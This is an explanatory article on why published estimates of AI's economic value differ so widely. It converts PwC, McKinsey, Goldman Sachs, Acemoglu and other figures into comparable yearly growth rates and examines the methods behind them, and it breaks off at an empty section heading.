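# Why headline estimates of AI's economic value differ by orders of magnitude

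## What the figures measure and how to compare them

Since about 2017, consultancies, banks and academic economists have published widely differing estimates of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic output. *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030* (Chainey, 2017), on the World Economic Forum's website, reported an estimate of $15.7 trillion from the accounting and consulting firm PwC. *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy* (Gordon and Murray, 2023), in Fortune, reported on a study by the consultancy McKinsey. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, 2023), from the bank Goldman Sachs, put the gain at 7 per cent of world output. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated a much smaller gain in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), with productivity in the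 United States rising by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), some researchers think AI could plausibly make the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year.

Two of these numbers are sums of money, two are percentages reached after a decade, and the last is a yearly rate of growth. They also refer to different regions and, less obviously, to different economic quantities. Arithmetic can remove part of the difference between them, and the rest is real disagreement.

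### Output, productivity and use-case value

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year; the world total is also called gross world product. PwC's $15.7 trillion is a GDP figure, so it means extra output in the single year 2030, not a cumulative total up to then. Because GDP counts what people pay, it leaves out consumer surplus, the amount users would be willing to pay for a product beyond its price. A free chatbot that saves someone an evening of paperwork therefore adds almost nothing to GDP.

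Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If total hours stay the same, a 1 per cent rise in labour productivity raises GDP by 1 per cent. If AI puts people out of work for long, total hours fall and GDP rises by less than productivity. In its best-known productivity estimate, a gain of just under 1.5 percentage points (pp) a year for the United States, Goldman Sachs assumes that most displaced workers find new jobs that are only slightly less productive.

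Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent refers to a narrower measure, total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output obtained from a given quantity of labour and capital together. A delivery company that buys its drivers bigger vans raises output per hour but also uses more capital. Its TFP rises only if deliveries grow by more than the added capital accounts for. A gain in TFP usually leads to a larger gain in labour productivity, because better technology makes new equipment more profitable and firms buy more of it. In the standard growth model, a 1 per cent rise in TFP eventually raises labour productivity by 1/(1 − α) per cent, where α is the share of national income that goes to capital owners. With α at about a third, the multiplier is about 1.5.

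Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a draft survey of fourteen estimates, records the same ratio in practice. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use a multiplier of about 1.5, and the OECD pairs a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 pp a year with a labour productivity gain of 0.4 to 0.9 pp. Acemoglu's GDP figure is accordingly higher than his TFP figure of 0.66 per cent. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the GDP figure as 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade. Comparing his TFP figure with another author's GDP figure therefore makes his forecast look about half as large as it is.

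McKinsey's headline figure measures use-case value, not output. Use-case value is what firms could gain if they all adopted a specified set of applications. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) lists 63 "use cases", meaning applications of generative AI to a specific business problem, such as writing marketing emails. It estimates that these could deliver $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year in lower costs and higher revenues. *AI could increase corporate profits by $4.4 trillion a year*, a shorter McKinsey article on the same research, describes the sum as equivalent to corporate profits, whereas Fortune's headline referred to "the global economy".

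Converting that sum into GDP requires a further model. If an insurer handles claims with fewer staff, its costs fall at once, but GDP rises only when the people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. If better advertising brings a shop more revenue, some of it may come from competitors. Competition may also turn the savings into lower prices, which benefits customers but leaves profits unchanged. McKinsey did estimate that generative AI could raise labour productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year through 2040. That figure can be compared with the others, though it seldom makes headlines.

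### Tasks and exposure

Many of the estimates start from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks some 900 occupations down into tasks and activities and rates the importance and difficulty of each. *Surveying forecasts of AI's economic effects*, a comparison of published figures by the asset manager Pictet, names O*NET as the source behind most of them. Researchers judge which activities AI could do and weight the result by employment or pay to get task exposure, the share of work AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it for that work. Hatzius and colleagues, for instance, counted 13 of 39 activities as exposed, up to level 4 on a 7-point scale of difficulty (working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a 4), and concluded that AI could automate a quarter of current work in the United States. Exposure is an upper limit on use. The adoption share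 is the part of the exposed tasks for which AI is used, or is profitable to use, by a given date, and it can be small. Acemoglu treats about 20 per cent of US tasks as exposed and expects AI to be profitable in 23 per cent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks.

### Baselines, levels and rates

Every figure for what AI "adds" is a difference from a baseline, the path the economy is assumed to follow without the AI effect. PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), the technical report behind the $15.7 trillion estimate, uses a baseline in which world GDP grows from about $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030. It estimates that AI would make GDP in 2030 up to 14 per cent higher. An increase of 14 per cent would mean growth of about 4 per cent a year instead of 3.

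AI's impact on output after 2030 depends on whether the gain is a level effect or a growth effect. A level effect lifts output to a higher path once, after which growth returns to its old rate, while a growth effect permanently raises the yearly growth rate. PwC describes a level effect, since it does not expect AI to change the world economy's long-run growth rate. Oxford Economics' *AI macroeconomic impact modelling* also includes a level-effect scenario, in which world growth averages close to 3 per cent in the 2030s, against 2.4 per cent on the baseline, then drifts back as adoption nears saturation.

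Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek combine a level effect and a growth effect in a calculation that Cunningham summarises. They assume that generative AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 per cent more productive, and that such work makes up 60 per cent of the economy. This level effect raises output by 18 per cent (0.3 × 0.6), which they spread over ten years. They also assume that the same workers invent things faster, which adds 1 percentage point a year to growth indefinitely. With baseline productivity growth of 1.5 per cent, output after twenty years is about 35 per cent above its starting point without AI, about 59 per cent above it with the level effect alone, and nearly double with both. Over longer horizons, the growth effect accounts for more of the gain.

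The size of an increase in output is also separate from its speed. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the case for very fast growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu point out that an argument can be right about how many times larger the economy will become without implying explosive growth, because the increase may take a long time. A tenfold increase over a decade requires growth of 26 per cent a year. Over a century it requires 2.3 per cent, which is slower than the US economy's average of about 3 per cent since 1947.

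A harder problem is that baselines already include gains from technology. Past growth came partly from computers, software and early machine learning, so a forecaster who extends the trend and then adds AI on top may count some of the same progress twice. AI's gross effect is its whole contribution, while its net effect is what it adds beyond the technology gains already in the baseline. PwC concedes that it cannot say exactly how much of its 14 per cent is additional. It assumes that AI introduced after 2017 comes on top of the trend, which it calls reasonable but does not test.

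Goldman Sachs has published both gross and adjusted estimates. According to its article *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, on the bank's follow-up work later in 2023, the productivity gains before adjustment could raise world GDP by as much as 15 per cent in the long run. The economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani lowered this estimate because their forecasts already included technological progress and underlying productivity growth had been slowing. Their adjusted estimate was an addition to US GDP growth of 0.4 pp by 2034. The same team's gross figure for US productivity, which newspapers have mostly quoted, is 1.5 pp.

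### Potentials, scenarios and forecasts

The figures also differ in what their authors commit to predicting. McKinsey's dollar range is the potential value if firms put every listed application into practice, and McKinsey gives no year for it.

Goldman Sachs' 7 per cent comes close to being one as well, despite the words "over a 10-year period". The ten years begin only when roughly half of all businesses have adopted generative AI. Hatzius and colleagues note that the electric motor and the personal computer reached that point about twenty years after they were invented. They also make the result conditional on AI delivering "on its promised capabilities", give a range of 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points around their US productivity figure, and explain that they left the findings out of the bank's baseline forecasts at the time because the uncertainty was too great. Reading the 7 per cent as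 Goldman Sachs' prediction for 2033 therefore overstates their confidence in it.

A scenario shows what would follow from stated assumptions, whether or not anyone thinks them likely. PwC's *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025), which announces the firm's newer study, gives three scenarios for 2035. The headline scenario depends on responsible deployment and public trust as well as technical success. With less trust and cooperation, the boost to GDP is 8 per cent, and in the pessimistic scenario it is 1 per cent.

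The figure of 30 per cent a year began as a threshold, the usual definition of "explosive" growth, but it also appears as a result in *GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Users set the model's assumptions, and Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on it, consider its default result for 2027, growth of 23 per cent, extremely unlikely to come true. Cunningham quotes Erdil, the paper's lead author, as saying he does not expect growth in the United States to average 30 per cent a year over the next ten years.

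A forecast is what its author expects to happen. Among the famous numbers, Acemoglu's estimate, which he frames as a ceiling, and Goldman Sachs's net 0.4 pp come closest to forecasts. Dated forecasts at the top of the range are rare. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which uses several of these figures as alternative futures, takes its fastest growth path from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that growth of 30 per cent a year or more could arrive by the end of this decade, which is a statement of possibility rather than expectation.

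### The conversions

The simplest way to compare the estimates is to convert them to extra growth per year. If AI makes output a fraction X higher than the baseline after n years, it adds approximately (1 + X)^(1/n) − 1 to annual growth.

Converted to annual rates, Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent over ten years is about 0.07 percentage points (pp) a year, Goldman Sachs' 7 per cent over ten years is about 0.7 pp, and PwC's 14 per cent over the fourteen years from 2016 to 2030 is about 0.94 pp. A gain of 1.5 pp a year compounds to 16 per cent over ten years (1.015^10 = 1.16). Growth of 30 per cent a year would multiply output almost fourteenfold in a decade (1.3^10 = 13.8), while the ordinary world rate of 3 per cent would increase it by about a third.

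PwC's newer figure is harder to compare because it is in percentage points of cumulative growth. If the world economy would have grown by a third by 2035 without AI, an extra 15 points would take it from 133 to 148 per cent of its starting size, about 11 per cent above the baseline. This fits PwC's statement that AI would add roughly 1 percentage point a year.

In the Goldman Sachs note, Hatzius and colleagues put the boost to world labour productivity at 1.4 pp a year for ten years. That compounds to 15 per cent, twice the 7 per cent they report for world GDP in the same note. The later article's "as much as 15%" matches the compounded figure. The two headline numbers, 7 per cent and 1.5 pp, are therefore different estimates, although people often quote them together as if they were one estimate in two units.

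Some published comparisons get these steps wrong. Pictet lists PwC's effect on world GDP as 1.38 per cent in a table of annual gains, apparently because someone divided 13.8 per cent by ten years instead of fourteen. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares an earlier version of Acemoglu's result, 0.71 per cent, with the 18 per cent a year in a scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and reports a 25-fold difference. But 0.71 per cent is a total for ten years, so the annual difference is about 250-fold. The quadrillion dollars in the article's title, by contrast, overstates the gap. It is meant to be the difference between the highest and lowest projections of US GDP by 2035, but an economy of about $30 trillion that grew by 30 per cent a year for a decade would produce a little over $400 trillion a year at the end, and would get near a quadrillion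 only if its output were summed over many years.

The table compares the main figures. Its last column shows growth above the baseline, which for the two fast-growth models is the published rate minus ordinary growth of 2 to 3 per cent.

| Estimate | Quantity | Region | Horizon | Published number | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | GDP | World | 2016 to 2030 | up to 14% ($15.7tn) | up to about 1 pp |
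| PwC, 2025 | GDP | World | to 2035 | up to 15 pp in total | up to about 1 pp |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Use-case value | World | undated | $2.6tn to $4.4tn a year | **does not convert to GDP** |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Labour productivity | 47 countries | to 2040 | 0.1 to 0.6% a year | 0.1 to 0.6 pp |
| Hatzius and colleagues, 2023 | GDP | World | ten years from wide adoption | 7% (almost $7tn) | 0.7 pp |
| Hatzius and colleagues, 2023 | Labour productivity | United States | ten years from wide adoption | just under 1.5 pp a year | 1.5 pp |
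| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | GDP, net | United States | by 2034 | 0.4 pp a year | 0.4 pp |
| Acemoglu, 2025 | TFP | United States | ten years | at most 0.66% | 0.07 pp of TFP; 0.1 to 0.2 pp of GDP |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | GDP | Advanced economies | full automation within 20 years | about 18% a year | about 16 pp |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | GDP | World | by 2035, default settings | 30% a year | about 27 pp |

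The labour productivity rows translate into GDP one for one only if total hours worked hold steady.

The consultancies' and the bank's estimates are close together when expressed as yearly growth. PwC's $15.7 trillion is more than twice Goldman Sachs' $7 trillion, but the two equal 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points a year. Most of the difference in dollars arose because PwC covered a longer period and applied its percentage to the larger economy of 2030. The top of McKinsey's productivity range is just below both growth figures.

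Acemoglu's estimate also moves closer to the others, but it remains well below them. Goldman Sachs' 1.5 pp is about 20 times his 0.07 pp. On a GDP basis, his figure becomes 0.11 to 0.16 pp, and Goldman Sachs' is 9 to 14 times as large. The bank's net figure of 0.4 pp is only about three times as large, but this comparison makes the estimates look more alike than they are, because Goldman Sachs has subtracted the overlap with past technology and Acemoglu has not. Differences in geographic coverage explain almost none of the gap. Acemoglu's figure covers only the United States, but PwC's gain for North America, 14.5 per cent, is nearly the same as its gain for the world, and Goldman Sachs' 1.5 pp for the United States is 1.4 pp globally.

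Ten years of the 30 per cent annual growth in the fast-growth models would leave the world economy about ten times its baseline size. Ten years of Goldman Sachs' gross productivity boost would leave the US economy at 1.16 times its baseline, and Acemoglu's estimate would leave it at 1.02 times at most. In yearly terms, the highest figure in the table is about eighteen times Goldman Sachs' and about two hundred times Acemoglu's. Changing the unit, region or period will not shrink these ratios much, because they come from different assumptions about how much work AI can take over, how soon firms will use it, and whether it speeds up invention.

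## How PwC arrived at $15.7 trillion

PwC estimated AI's direct effects on how much workers produce and what consumers want to buy, then fed both into a model of the world economy. It published the result in June 2017 in *Sizing the prize*, a report for business executives, and explained the method in a 2018 technical report. PwC defined AI broadly enough to include robots and driverless vehicles but left out technologies that nobody had conceived of in 2017, so the estimate probably excludes much of what generative AI has since made possible.

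The $15.7 trillion is the difference in 2030 GDP between two runs of PwC's model, the $114 trillion baseline and a run with the new AI. GDP is 13.8 per cent higher in the second run, which PwC rounds to "up to 14%". "Up to" is appropriate because PwC published three other runs, all with smaller gains. PwC's press release, *AI to drive GDP gains of $15.7 trillion with productivity improvements* (2017), omits those words and says world GDP "will be 14% higher".

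### The model of the world economy

PwC used a computable general-equilibrium (CGE) model, in which prices, wages, spending and investment across the whole economy adjust to one another. "Computable" means that a computer solves the equations with real data. The World Bank, the OECD and the European Commission use CGE models to study topics such as taxes and trade policy.

PwC started with a table of who buys what from whom, taken from the Global Trade Analysis Project at Purdue University. The table covers 140 countries and 57 sectors in 2011, which PwC merged into seven regions and seven sectors so that the model could run year by year. In the model's equations, households buy what suits them best at current prices, firms produce what earns the most profit, and every dollar that one party spends is another's income. PwC solved the equations for the prices at which supply matches demand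 in every market. To add AI, it changed selected numbers, such as output per hour in Chinese manufacturing, and solved the model again.

This method picks up effects that simple multiplication would miss. For example, if AI makes builders more productive, they put up more buildings and order more steel, and the steelmakers order more from their own suppliers. But a CGE model only works through the consequences of the changes its users enter, so the estimate can be no more reliable than those inputs. PwC found that each region's GDP gain from productivity closely followed the size of the productivity change PwC had entered. It also warned that it had set the model's responses to suit the world economy, not individual countries, and that economists have checked very few CGE models against history.

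### Productivity gains, estimated from older technology

PwC found no data on how much AI firms used, by country or by industry. As a substitute it took the stock of software, databases, computer hardware and machinery between 1997 and 2015, mostly from the KLEMS databases, which record capital, labour and output by industry. It then estimated how output per hour had changed with the amount of this equipment per worker:

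growth in output per hour = β × growth in equipment per worker + industry trend + effect of other factors

The other factors are the remaining capital stock, research spending and the share of workers with a higher education. β is an elasticity, the percentage by which output per hour changes when equipment per worker rises by 1 per cent. PwC estimated it for one country in each region and applied it to the whole region. The estimates are 0.94 for China, 0.51 for North America (from US data) and 0.21 for Northern Europe (from UK data). With these values, 10 per cent more equipment per worker would raise output per hour by about 9 per cent in China, 5 per cent in North America and 2 per cent in Northern Europe.

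PwC argues that the substitute gives an unbiased estimate as long as AI affects productivity in the same way as the other technologies in the group. That is a strong assumption, because the group counts a payroll program from 2003 and a factory press as AI, and the data contain very little that anyone would now call AI.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because firms tend to buy equipment when business is good, and output per hour often rises in the same years. PwC guarded against shared long-run trends by using year-to-year changes and giving each industry its own trend. It got similar results when it allowed for shocks that hit all industries at once. But a good year in a single industry could still have raised both equipment purchases and output per hour.

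The estimates look too large to be the effect of equipment alone. In the standard growth model, a 1 per cent rise in capital per worker raises output per hour by capital's share of national income, which is about a third of 1 per cent for all types of capital together. PwC's figure for only part of the capital stock is 0.51 in North America and nearly three times a third in China. PwC puts the Chinese result down to catching up, since new technology adds more where productivity starts low. But in the same national regression, each 1 per cent increase in China's other capital goes with a fall of 0.94 per cent in output per hour, which PwC does not discuss. It is hard to see why more buildings, say, would make workers so much less productive. More likely, the two kinds of capital grew together and the method could not tell their effects apart. (In the sector-by-sector version the fall is 0.63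 per cent and not statistically significant.)

For the model, PwC broke the elasticities down by industry, which gave 35 estimates across five regions. For Latin America, it had only twelve yearly observations for Argentina as a whole. Nine of the 35 estimates were not statistically significant even at the 90 per cent level, meaning that chance could easily have produced them if the true effect were zero. PwC used them anyway, arguing that an effect of exactly zero is implausible where automation is certain to happen, and that an uncertain estimate is still the best one available. This is reasonable, because replacing every uncertain figure with zero would lower the total without good reason. But some important inputs are weak as a result. One of the nine is the estimate of 0.73 for health, education and other public services in North America, a sector to which PwC attributes a 26 per cent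 gain.

Two of the nine estimates were negative, at −0.05 for consumer goods, hotels and restaurants in Northern Europe and −0.06 for energy and mining in Southern Europe. PwC set both to zero, reasoning that a negative effect of automation on productivity is "nonsensical" and must be noise. But noise pushes estimates up as well as down, so changing only the negative ones biases the total upwards, though only slightly because there are just two and both are small.

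PwC then estimated how much AI per worker would grow by 2030. It assumed that every job to which an earlier PwC study had given at least a 70 per cent chance of automation by 2030 would be lost. It calculated the wages that firms would save and assumed that they would spend part of the savings on AI, in line with AI-type equipment's current share of their investment. It also added equipment that helps workers instead of replacing them, projecting the amount from the past trend. The remaining workers therefore had more AI each, partly because there were fewer of them. Finally, PwC assumed slower adoption in regions with low scores on the Global Innovation Index, an international ranking of countries' capacity to innovate.

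PwC also used substitute data in several of these steps. It had no automation data for China, so it used South Korea's. For Latin America, it used data from Chile, which accounts for 5 per cent of the region's GDP.

The resulting productivity gain is $6.6 trillion in 2030, or 5.8 per cent of GDP. Spread over fourteen years, it adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, less than half the rate implied by the headline $15.7 trillion.

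### Consumption gains

The other $9.1 trillion, or 58 per cent of the 2030 gain, comes from better products. Most estimates of AI's economic effect count only productivity, and PwC knew of no earlier study that had explored the gains from better products in detail.

PwC's specialists and Fraunhofer, a European research organisation, collected nearly 300 applications of AI, some already in use and others only conceivable. They scored each from 1 to 5 for its effect on quality, personalisation and the customer's time. For quality, a 5 meant a matter of life and death, such as a car that avoids accidents, and a 1 meant the customer would notice virtually no difference. For personalisation, a 5 went to products that everyone currently gets in the same form, such as call-centre service. Health, education and other public services had the highest average personalisation score of any sector, at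 4.3, while energy and mining averaged 1.0.

PwC then converted the scores to percentages. For personalisation, it used a Deloitte consumer survey, from which it calculated that people would pay on average 25 per cent more for a personalised product. PwC assigned the full premium to a score of 5 and no premium to a score of 1, and used a curve to set the values in between. The survey asked about fifteen product lines, including footwear, holidays and soft drinks. It did not cover schooling or hospital care, although they belong to the sector that PwC expected AI to personalise most. PwC then entered the result in the model as an increase in the variety of goods on sale.

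For quality, PwC found too little research, so it asked its own UK economists for the lowest effect on consumers that each score could reasonably imply. For time saved, it estimated people's waking hours from a phone app called Sleep Alarm and used a data analytics firm's conversion from scores to hours. The time savings added almost nothing to its GDP estimate.

PwC found that better products had a limited direct effect on GDP, because they do not give people more money to spend. Most of the gain comes later. Higher demand raises profits, which attract new firms, and the added competition lowers prices, so people can buy more with the same income. Because this takes years, consumption provides only about 45 per cent of the total gain between 2017 and 2030, though it provides well over half in 2030 itself. The effect is largest in China, where PwC considers markets less competitive, so each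 new firm lowers prices more.

The $9.1 trillion therefore depends on new firms being able to compete. PwC assumes they can enter markets on the same terms as in 2017, but concedes that entry may be harder if established firms keep nearly exclusive control of their data. In *Sizing the prize*, however, PwC told executives that early adopters' customer data would make it harder and harder for slower rivals to keep up, and could make the leaders' advantage "unassailable". If that happened, much of the consumption gain would disappear.

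### The regional results

The table shows PwC's results by region. The gains are percentages of GDP in 2030.

| Region | National elasticity | Productivity | Consumption | Total | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.94 | 13.3% | 12.8% | 26.1% | $7.0tn |
| North America | 0.51 | 6.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | $3.7tn |
| Southern Europe | 0.20 | 4.1% | 7.5% | 11.5% | $0.7tn |
| Developed Asia | 0.50 | 3.9% | 6.5% | 10.4% | $0.9tn |
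| Northern Europe | 0.21 | 2.3% | 7.6% | 9.9% | $1.8tn |
| Rest of world | none | 1.1% | 4.5% | 5.6% | $1.2tn |
| Latin America | 0.10 | 1.7% | 3.7% | 5.4% | $0.5tn |
| World | | 5.8% | 8.0% | 13.8% | $15.7tn |

China's productivity gain is worth about $3.6 trillion, more than half of the global productivity gain of $6.6 trillion. The global figure therefore depends largely on the doubtful Chinese elasticities and the South Korean automation data.

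The "rest of world" region includes Africa, Oceania, Russia, the Middle East and much of Asia, including India and Indonesia. PwC modelled no AI adoption there because it lacked the data, so the region's $1.2 trillion gain comes entirely from trade with countries that adopt AI. PwC reasonably cites this gap, particularly for India, as a reason its world total may be too low. In the model, the region still gains slightly more in percentage terms than Latin America, which does adopt AI. Trade patterns may explain this, but the result suggests that for the poorer regions, assumptions about trade matter as much as assumptions about AI.

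### What PwC tested

PwC ran three further versions of the model, changing one assumption each time. When AI took until 2040 to reach the level of use originally expected for 2030, the gain in 2030 fell to $11.2 trillion, or 9.8 per cent of GDP. When adoption began more slowly and then caught up, the gain was $14.2 trillion. When consumers valued better quality 35 per cent less, the gain was $15.2 trillion.

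PwC tested only timing and one of its conversions. It concluded that only the pace of adoption made a material difference, and it expressed strong confidence in the size of its estimate. It deliberately did not vary the elasticities, the automation forecasts or the scores for the 300 applications, because it considered the data and methods behind them robust. Yet published estimates of the share of American jobs at high risk of automation already ranged from 9 to 47 per cent. PwC also never varied the 25 per cent premium for personalised products or the ease with which new firms enter a market.

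If China's elasticity were 0.21, like Northern Europe's, and its productivity gain shrank in proportion, the world total would fall by about $2.8 trillion, according to a rough calculation. That is a larger drop than in two of PwC's three tests.

PwC's quality test was also milder than the one it had announced. In 2017 it promised to examine what would happen if the improvements in product quality "do not materialise". Instead, it reduced their value by about a third, even though it called this the least rigorous part of its calculation. The lowest published figure, $11.2 trillion, is for a case in which AI arrives late but every other assumption holds, so it is not a lower limit on what AI might add.

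### Past AI gains in the baseline

PwC's baseline assumes that technology keeps changing at its historical pace. According to the technical report, this includes some benefits of the AI that firms were using before 2017. *Sizing the prize* raises the more serious possibility that new technologies are what keeps growth at its usual rate as older ones contribute less. In that case, part of AI's contribution is needed just to reach the baseline's $114 trillion.

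PwC assumes that the new AI comes on top of the trend, but it projected one of its inputs, equipment that helps workers, by extending the past trend in such equipment. The resulting overlap is probably modest, because in North America PwC attributes only 0.8 per cent of GDP to equipment that helps workers, compared with 5.7 per cent to equipment that replaces them.

### The 2025 study

In April 2025, PwC estimated that AI could add up to 15 percentage points of extra world growth by 2035. *Value in motion* again describes a CGE model with data from the Global Trade Analysis Project. The method is simpler than the earlier one in that AI enters through only two inputs, but it is more speculative in another respect. The inputs are the productivity that firms gain by adopting AI and the number of new tasks that people get to do for each task AI takes over.

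PwC began with workshops in which specialists described three possible futures. In "Trust-Based Transformation", countries cooperate and firms use AI responsibly. In "Tense Transition", national and regional interests fragment the technology. In "Turbulent Times", careless use leads to harmful incidents and businesses lose faith in AI.

PwC used a second model to turn these scenarios into rates of adoption. The model simulates individual companies, with links between factors such as AI incidents, public trust, regulation and investment. PwC had no measurements of how strong these links were, so it assigned each one a size from extra small to extra large, with each size twice as strong as the one before. It also chose the mix of companies. In the best scenario, about two-thirds have fully responsible practices, and in the worst, about two-thirds do no more than the law requires. PwC says these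 shares came from discussions with its own specialists.

The main numbers for the CGE model also differ by scenario:

| Scenario | Productivity gain from adopting AI | New human tasks for every ten automated | AI's effect on world GDP by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Based Transformation | 33% | 12 | up to 15 pp |
| Tense Transition | 17% | 10 | 8 |
| Turbulent Times | 1% | 8 | 1 |

The results closely follow the productivity gains that PwC used as inputs. Halving the gain roughly halves the effect on GDP, and cutting the gain to 1 per cent removes nearly all of the effect. PwC based these gains partly on a study of German firms. *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2023) found that firms that used AI were more productive, and the result held for several measures of AI use. The journal received the paper in October 2022, a month before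 OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the evidence predates the current generation of AI.

That finding concerns the use of AI, not trust in it. PwC linked it to trust by choosing values from the high, middle or low end of the published research to suit each scenario. The gap between 15 and 1 reflects PwC's judgement of how much trust matters, which nobody measured, though firms plausibly gain less from AI that they and their customers distrust. *The leader's guide to value in motion* (Hawk, van Hoof and colleagues, 2025) describes the top figure as an upper bound and "a thought experiment, not a forecast".

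PwC dealt with the baseline more directly this time. It took a standard projection of world growth, which already assumes gradual technical progress, and cut the growth by a fifth to remove the part due to AI. The fifth is a guess based on a 2011 McKinsey study of the internet. The cut avoids double counting, but it makes the gain of 15 percentage points a gross effect. Hawk and colleagues put baseline growth to 2035 at about 33 per cent before climate damage, so a fifth is about 7 or 8 percentage points. About half of the headline gain therefore only restores growth that the standard projection already included.

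PwC lowered the baseline again for climate damage, using a paper that the journal *Nature* later retracted. This affects the path without AI more than it affects the differences between the scenarios.

Sources also differ on the unit of the headline figure. The press release gives 15 "percentage points", whereas Hawk and colleagues write that the economy could be nearly 15 per cent bigger than expected. PwC's dollar figures fit the press release better. In the best scenario, after climate costs, PwC says the world economy would "expand by 11%", from $132 trillion to $144 trillion, but that $12 trillion increase is only 9 per cent of $132 trillion. If $132 trillion is the baseline after climate damage, 26 per cent above the starting level, then the economy started at about $105 trillion, and $12 trillion is about 11 per cent of that. By the same calculation, 15 percentage points is nearly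 $16 trillion.

That is almost the same sum as in 2017, but the two estimates do not confirm each other, because they are built from different inputs. Gains from better and more varied products made up 58 per cent of the 2017 figure and are not among the inputs to the new one. Productivity added 5.8 per cent to world GDP in the first study and has to account for almost the whole gain in the second. The coverage has changed too. India, which adopted no AI in the 2017 model, now has its own results, and Bizcommunity's *PwC's AI findings highlight potential 15% uplift in global economy by 2035* reports a gain of up to 4.9 percentage points for Africa.

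## How McKinsey arrived at $2.6 to $4.4 trillion

McKinsey arrived at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion by listing things a business could do with generative AI, estimating what each would save, and adding up the savings across industries as if every company had adopted all of them. Unlike PwC, it did not put its assumptions through a model of the whole economy.

### From one function to 63 use cases

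Customer service is one of the simpler cases. McKinsey's 2023 report estimates that generative AI could save companies 30 to 45 per cent of what they now spend on it. Worldwide, this comes to roughly $340 billion to $470 billion a year, which implies total spending on customer service of a little over $1 trillion. A bank with a $100 million call centre would contribute $30 million to $45 million to the estimated savings.

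Part of the evidence comes from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of a company with about 5,000 support agents, where an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 per cent. That cuts the labour cost of each problem by about 12 per cent, well short of the 30 per cent at the bottom of McKinsey's range. The rest of the saving has to come from customers who never reach a person. According to Gordon and Murray, McKinsey thought generative AI could reduce the contacts that people handle by up to 50 per cent, even though machines already dealt with half of all contacts at North American banks, telecoms companies and utilities. If the AI cost nothing, a company would reach McKinsey's range once machines took over a further 20 to 37 per cent of the contacts that people handle now. This is plausible, especially with the AI of late 2026, but the measured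 effect accounts for less than half of the assumed saving.

McKinsey treated the other functions similarly. It estimated that generative AI could replace 20 to 45 per cent of spending on software engineering, and that the gain in marketing would be worth 5 to 15 per cent of its budget. About three-quarters of the total comes from four areas: customer service, marketing and sales, software engineering, and product research and development.

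McKinsey took the 63 use cases from its proprietary database of AI applications and drew on more than 100 of its own experts. It published savings rates for the largest functions, so outsiders can check its arithmetic for customer service. But they can't see how much McKinsey thinks each industry spends on each function, which applications it considered and dropped, or how far its experts disagreed. They also can't tell which savings come from clients' results and which from judgement. PwC, by contrast, printed its elasticities with their statistical significance, so readers could see that some were weak.

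Some applications raise revenue instead of cutting costs, and McKinsey converted those gains into equivalent cost savings. Suppose AI-written advertising brings a retailer 10 per cent more sales for each dollar of marketing. The retailer could then make the same sales as before by spending $91 instead of $100, and McKinsey would count the $9 saved rather than the extra sales. This puts all the gains in the same unit and avoids assuming that any market will grow. The method is cautious, but it does not fully allow for competition. If every retailer gets better advertising, the campaigns partly cancel out, and a retailer that cut its marketing budget by 9 per cent would lose sales to its rivals.

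### The larger totals

McKinsey also published three larger sums, and the four figures overlap.

| Component | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Generative AI, 63 use cases | $2.6tn to $4.4tn |
| Generative AI, all worker productivity, including the use cases | $6.1tn to $7.9tn |
| Other AI and analytics | $11.0tn to $17.7tn |
| All AI and analytics (second and third rows) | $17.1tn to $25.6tn |

For the second row, McKinsey started from jobs instead of business problems. It divided about 850 occupations into more than 2,100 work activities and estimated how much generative AI could raise productivity in each activity. This captures small uses that a list of applications would leave out, such as a surveyor asking a chatbot to tidy up a report.

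The two methods count some of the same savings. When a support agent answers customers faster, the gain counts towards both the customer-service use case and the agent's occupation. McKinsey assumed that the cost reductions in its use cases came from higher labour productivity, and it subtracted the overlap before combining the two. This left an extra $3.5 trillion at both ends of the range (6.1 − 2.6 and 7.9 − 4.4). Adding the first two rows would count the use cases twice.

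Most of the grand total, $11.0 trillion to $17.7 trillion, comes from methods older than generative AI, used for tasks such as forecasting demand or spotting faulty parts in photographs. This range updates an estimate of $9.5 trillion to $15.4 trillion from McKinsey's April 2018 study of more than 400 applications. The low end rose by 16 per cent and the high end by 15 per cent. Such similar increases suggest that McKinsey mainly rescaled the old figures to a larger economy.

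McKinsey also says that generative AI would increase the value of AI and analytics by 15 to 40 per cent. Getting this range requires dividing the lowest estimate for generative AI by the highest for the older methods (2.6 / 17.7 = 15 per cent), and the highest by the lowest (4.4 / 11.0 = 40 per cent). Dividing low by low and high by high gives about 24 and 25 per cent, so the wide range reflects the assumption that one kind of AI could produce high value while the other produces low value.

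### What the method leaves out

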